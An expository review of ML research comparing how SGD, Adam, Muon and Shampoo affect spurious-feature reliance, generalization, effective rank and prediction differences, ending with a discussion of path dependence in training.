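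Vasudeva and colleagues proved that, on three clusters of data, sign descent learns a bent boundary where gradient descent learns a straight line. They then tested whether Adam relies less than SGD on simple spurious features, which correlate with the correct label in the training data but not elsewhere.

In one test, researchers trained two-layer networks with SGD and Adam to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and 2s. In the training images, every 0 had a red patch in the corner and every other digit had a green one. When the researchers swapped the colours, the SGD network was 66.6% accurate and the Adam network was 86% accurate. The SGD network also gave the same answer as a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

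In a harder test, Vasudeva and colleagues used images of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determined the label, and the digit matched the label 95% of the time. Over five seeds, worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Guessing would give 50%, so both networks usually followed the digit when it contradicted the photograph. They then retrained only the last layer, on data where the digit no longer predicted the label. Worst-group accuracy rose to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. Both networks had therefore learned to recognize vehicles better than their original accuracy indicated, and the network trained with Adam had learned more than the one trained with SGD.

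They also fine-tuned pre-trained networks on four public benchmarks, with four runs for each optimizer:

| Benchmark | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Average, SGD | Average, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 72.0% | 73.4% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| CelebA | Blonde hair or not | Gender | 67.6% | 68.2% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | 54.4% | 67.2% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
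| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mentions of demographic groups | 43.7% | 69.6% | 73.0% | 83.7% |

On the two image benchmarks, Adam's gain in the worst group was smaller than the spread between runs, which was about 1 to 3 points. On the text benchmarks, the gains were 13 and 26 points, but only Adam was tuned over more than one learning rate, although each optimizer had four combinations of settings. On CivilComments, SGD was also almost 11 points worse on average, so it may have trained badly, and the experiment can't distinguish this from a greater reliance on the cue.

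A synthetic task gives cleaner evidence, because Vasudeva and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each optimizer. The label is a complicated function of eight inputs, and one other input matches it 90% of the time. They also varied the starting weights, which makes this a crossed design. The table gives test accuracy over five seeds, at the lowest training loss that both optimizers reached:

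| Starting weights | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Standard uniform | 95.6% | 97.3% |
| Normal, scale 0.01 | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Normal, scale 0.1 | 96.1% | 97.8% |
| Normal, scale 1 | 89.6% | 97.9% |

Changing the starting weights moved SGD's accuracy by 6.5 points and Adam's by 0.8. The gap between the optimizers was 1.7 points with the standard initialization and 8.3 points with the largest one. Das and colleagues found the same kind of interaction in image classifiers, where the initialization scale mattered far more for SGD with a low learning rate than for Adam.

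### A faint cue reverses the ranking

Dragutinović and colleagues found cases where SGD resists a misleading cue better. They added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit. Both the pixel and the shape predicted the label perfectly in training. They then tested the networks on images where the two conflicted, such as a 5 with the pixel for a 4. They tuned the learning rate for SGD, Adam and Muon.

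On the conflicting images, the SGD network followed the shape more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. This difference persisted when the researchers trained for 100 epochs instead of 10, by which point the SGD network's accuracy on these images had stabilized. A linear classifier attached to the last hidden layer could detect both features throughout training, so both networks had the same information but weighted it differently.

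Muon and Adam both did worse than SGD when the pixel was faint and better when it was bright. The theory for deep linear networks suggests why. In that theory, gradient descent learns strong components first, while simplified Muon learns all components at the same speed. SGD learns the shape first when the pixel is faint, because the shape is then the stronger feature, and learns the pixel first when it is bright. Muon learns both together, which helps when the pixel dominates and hurts when the shape does.

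This fits with Vasudeva and colleagues' results, because their cues were the dominant features. A coloured patch is easier to learn than a digit's shape, and a digit is easier to learn than a photograph of a truck. SGD's preference for the dominant feature helps when that feature is the right one and hurts when it is misleading, so neither optimizer is more robust in general.

The result with the faint pixel has one practical limit. Dragutinović and colleagues compared the highest accuracy each network reached at any point in training on images without the pixel. Someone who didn't know the pixel was misleading wouldn't have such images for choosing when to stop training, and could stop at a worse point.

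### Learning a rule that several cases share

Dragutinović and colleagues also built tasks in which a network could either learn one general rule or memorize each case. In one task, seven input sources each encode the numbers 1 to 4 in a different way, and seven outputs must each produce the vector assigned to the number. All the information passes through one shared layer. The training data covered only 14 of the 49 input-output pairings.

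SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the 14 pairings, but only the SGD network also worked on the other 35. The shared layer had a rank of about 4 after SGD, one for each number, and a much higher effective rank after simplified Muon. Under SGD, a component that serves all the pairings grows fastest because it receives gradients from all of them. Simplified Muon removes this advantage, and Dragutinović and colleagues argue that other conditions, such as the random starting weights, can then determine which solution the network learns.

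An experiment with small transformers gave a similar result. The task was to count around a circle of eight numbers in fixed steps, so a step of 3 gives 1, 4, 7, 2 and so on. The training data contained the steps 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The network trained with SGD handled the unseen step −2 nearly as well as the step 2, but those trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW did not. SGD failed to learn the task until the researchers raised the first layer's learning rate to five times the second layer's.

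### Batch size can restore the preference for strong features

Whether Muon treats features equally depends on how noisy its gradients are, according to *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026). For example, if the gradient is 4 for a strong component and 1 for a weak one, simplified Muon without noise moves both at speed 1. If random noise with a standard deviation of 10 is added to each gradient before Muon discards its size, the strong component moves in the right direction on 66% of steps and the weak one on 54%. Their average speeds are then 0.31 and 0.08, a ratio close to the 4 to 1 of gradient descent.

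Jacobs and Burkholz derived this effect for deep linear networks and then looked for it in larger networks. In a vision transformer trained with Muon on ImageNet, smaller batches led to lower effective rank at every learning rate they tried. The effective rank of the query-key product was about 42% higher at the largest batch size than at the smallest. The trend was in the same direction but much smaller in a language model with 162 million parameters. Quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by 0.6%, or by 0.3% when they raised the learning rate in proportion.

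Vasudeva and colleagues saw something similar with Adam on the three clusters, where batches of 50 produced a straighter boundary than the full batch. But small batches do not always restore the preference for strong features. Dragutinović and colleagues used batches of 64 images, and the network they trained with Muon still followed the faint pixel more than the one trained with SGD.

### Equal error with different predictions

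The optimizers' networks differ in accuracy in the misleading-cue experiments, but *Same Error, Different Function* examines networks with nearly the same accuracy at forecasting how much the share prices of large American companies will fluctuate the next day. The researchers trained four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each of the 12 combinations, and ran each combination 13 times. They could not statistically distinguish the average errors in 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations. A simple linear model had a slightly lower error than any of the networks.

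On 564,795 new observations, the typical distance D between the fully connected networks' predictions was 0.040 for two Adam runs, 0.012 for two Muon runs and 0.054 for an Adam run and a Muon run. The distance between optimizers was 1.35 times the larger of the two distances within an optimizer. This ratio was 1.22 for the convolutional network, 1.33 for the recurrent network and 1.08 for the transformer, which was not clearly above 1.

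Those runs had different seeds, so the researchers also trained all the networks from three shared sets of starting weights, with the same batches in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the predictions of networks trained with two different optimizers were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those from repeated runs with either optimizer. The exception was again the transformer with Adam and Muon. In these paired runs, the predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the error sizes differed by less than 0.7% of it.

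The recurrent network trained with Adam drew mostly on recent days, while the one trained with Muon gave more weight to days in the middle of its 100-day window. Such differences can matter to an investor. Two fully connected networks trained with different optimizers led to portfolios with almost the same return relative to risk (Sharpe ratios of 0.420 and 0.411), but one portfolio required about 55% more trading than the other (daily turnover of 16.3% versus 10.5%). These portfolio figures include the years on which the networks were trained.

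Optimizers can therefore reach equal error with different solutions. But the researchers don't attribute the whole difference to update geometry, because the optimizers also had different learning rates. When they continued an SGD run of the fully connected network at a tenth of its learning rate, the sharpness rose from about 29 to 85 and the loss kept falling, so SGD's solution reflected its learning rate as well as its update rule.

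### Internal representations

Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network with one hidden layer on three tasks in turn, each using the same handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately and started them from the same weights. The network trained with Shampoo had the representation with the lowest effective rank. After the third task, it was also the most accurate across all three, because it had forgotten less of the earlier ones.

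Their explanation is that SGD and AdamW adjust each weight without accounting for how the other weights are changing. The updates overshoot and then correct, which spreads the representation over more directions than the task needs. Shampoo accounts for some of these interactions between weights. In a second experiment, a network learned pairs of digits one pair at a time. It forgot the early pairs much faster when trained with Adam than with Shampoo, even when Adam used a lower learning rate. Its representations of different digits were also more alike with Adam.

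The networks started from the same weights, so initialization can't explain the difference in rank. However, the evidence is a plot from one small network, and the researchers used the test error to decide when to stop training on each task. They also give no measure of how much the rank would vary between two Shampoo runs.

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* compares Muon, a close relative of Shampoo, with SGD and Adam on ImageNet classifiers, and with Adam alone on language models, which SGD does not train well. Networks trained with Muon had hidden states with the highest effective rank, which fits with the more even singular values that Zhang and colleagues measured in Muon-trained weights. They also did better on corrupted images and text, and after adaptation to new tasks.

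The studies also disagree about whether a high effective rank is good:

| Experiment | Lower effective rank | Higher effective rank | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits in sequence | Shampoo | SGD, AdamW | Lower rank (less forgetting) |
| Seven inputs and outputs | SGD | Simplified Muon | Lower rank (unseen pairings) |
| Vision transformer on ImageNet | Muon, small batches | Muon, large batches | Usually lower rank (accuracy) |
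| Corrupted inputs and new tasks | SGD, Adam | Muon | Higher rank (robustness and transfer) |

Effective rank distinguishes the optimizers' solutions but doesn't show which is better. A low rank helps when the task has a few underlying components and the network finds them, while a high rank can preserve features that a later task needs but the original didn't. Some of the experiments measured the effective rank of weights, and others measured that of activations.

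### Tuning as a rival explanation

Besides giving the linear example in which adaptive methods fail, Wilson and colleagues trained practical networks on image and language tasks in 2017. Adaptive methods did worse than SGD on new data, often even when they fitted the training data better. Later work on tuning found that this ranking depends on which hyperparameter values researchers search, although many researchers had taken it to be general.

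As in the linear proofs, a large stability constant ε makes Adam behave like SGD with momentum. For example, if ε is 1, the gradients are much smaller than 1, the learning rate is 1 and β₁ is 0.9, each Adam step is about the same as a step of SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9. A thorough search that includes such settings should not rank Adam far below SGD with momentum, but a search that fixes ε at 10⁻⁸ can. When a search picks a large ε, however, Adam matches SGD's accuracy by giving up its own update geometry.

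A gap in accuracy between optimizers does not prove that update geometry caused it, because the gap may disappear with retuning. Das and colleagues found that SGD's dependence on initialization disappeared this way. A fair hyperparameter search for each optimizer shows how good a network each can produce, but it does not isolate the effect of the update rule.

Recent comparisons that tuned the optimizers rank them differently. Muon beat Adam in Stupariu and Manolache's study of 3D objects and in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, which used the same search protocol for every optimizer. Das and colleagues got their most accurate networks with SGD, though they tuned Adam less thoroughly. In the financial forecasts, the optimizers mostly tied. Muon has done well in many 2026 comparisons, but its lead depends on the task.

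### Path dependence

Some AI safety researchers use the term path dependence for the sensitivity of a model's final behaviour to the details of its training. They are most interested in behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. If path dependence is low, two laboratories that train similar models in slightly different ways should get models that behave similarly. If it is high, small changes in training could change how a model generalizes, but a check made halfway through training would be more likely to remain valid at the end.

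The experiments with misleading cues show that the optimizer can affect a network's behaviour outside the training data even when it hardly affects behaviour on that data. The clearest case is the images with a conflicting pixel, where the label a network assigns depends on which of two equally predictive features it relies on, and the training data do not determine which one it uses.

Such a difference can be systematic. If SGD networks usually follow the shape and Muon networks usually follow the pixel, the behaviour can be predicted from the training recipe and is not determined by the random seed.

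Early preferences did not always last. With SGD, the preference for the digit's shape developed early and lasted for 100 epochs. On the synthetic task with eight relevant inputs, Vasudeva and colleagues found that networks trained with either optimizer learned the misleading input early, but Adam networks largely forgot it as they learned the real rule, while SGD networks kept it. A check early in training would therefore have predicted the final behaviour better under SGD than under Adam.

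For ordinary text, the optimizer seems to matter less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, trained language models with 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters using six optimizers, including Adam, Lion and Muon. For each model size, all runs started from the same weights and saw the same stream of text, and the researchers tuned each optimizer's learning rate. The difference in loss between two models was nearly constant across held-out text, so if one model's loss was 0.1 lower on one batch, it was about 0.1 lower on the others. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly constant difference, the agreement between Adam and each of the other five optimizers rose above 0.95 after 2,000 steps.

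The models' weights and hidden states still differed greatly between optimizers. Training on text from a different source could break the pattern, so the data had more influence than the optimizer on which text had high loss. But these results do not show that the models would behave alike on every input. The researchers averaged the loss over batches of text, which can hide disagreements about single tokens. The loss also depends only on the probability of the correct token, so two models with equal loss can favour different wrong tokens. Finally, held-out text from the same source rarely contradicts the patterns in the training data, unlike the images with the wrong pixel.
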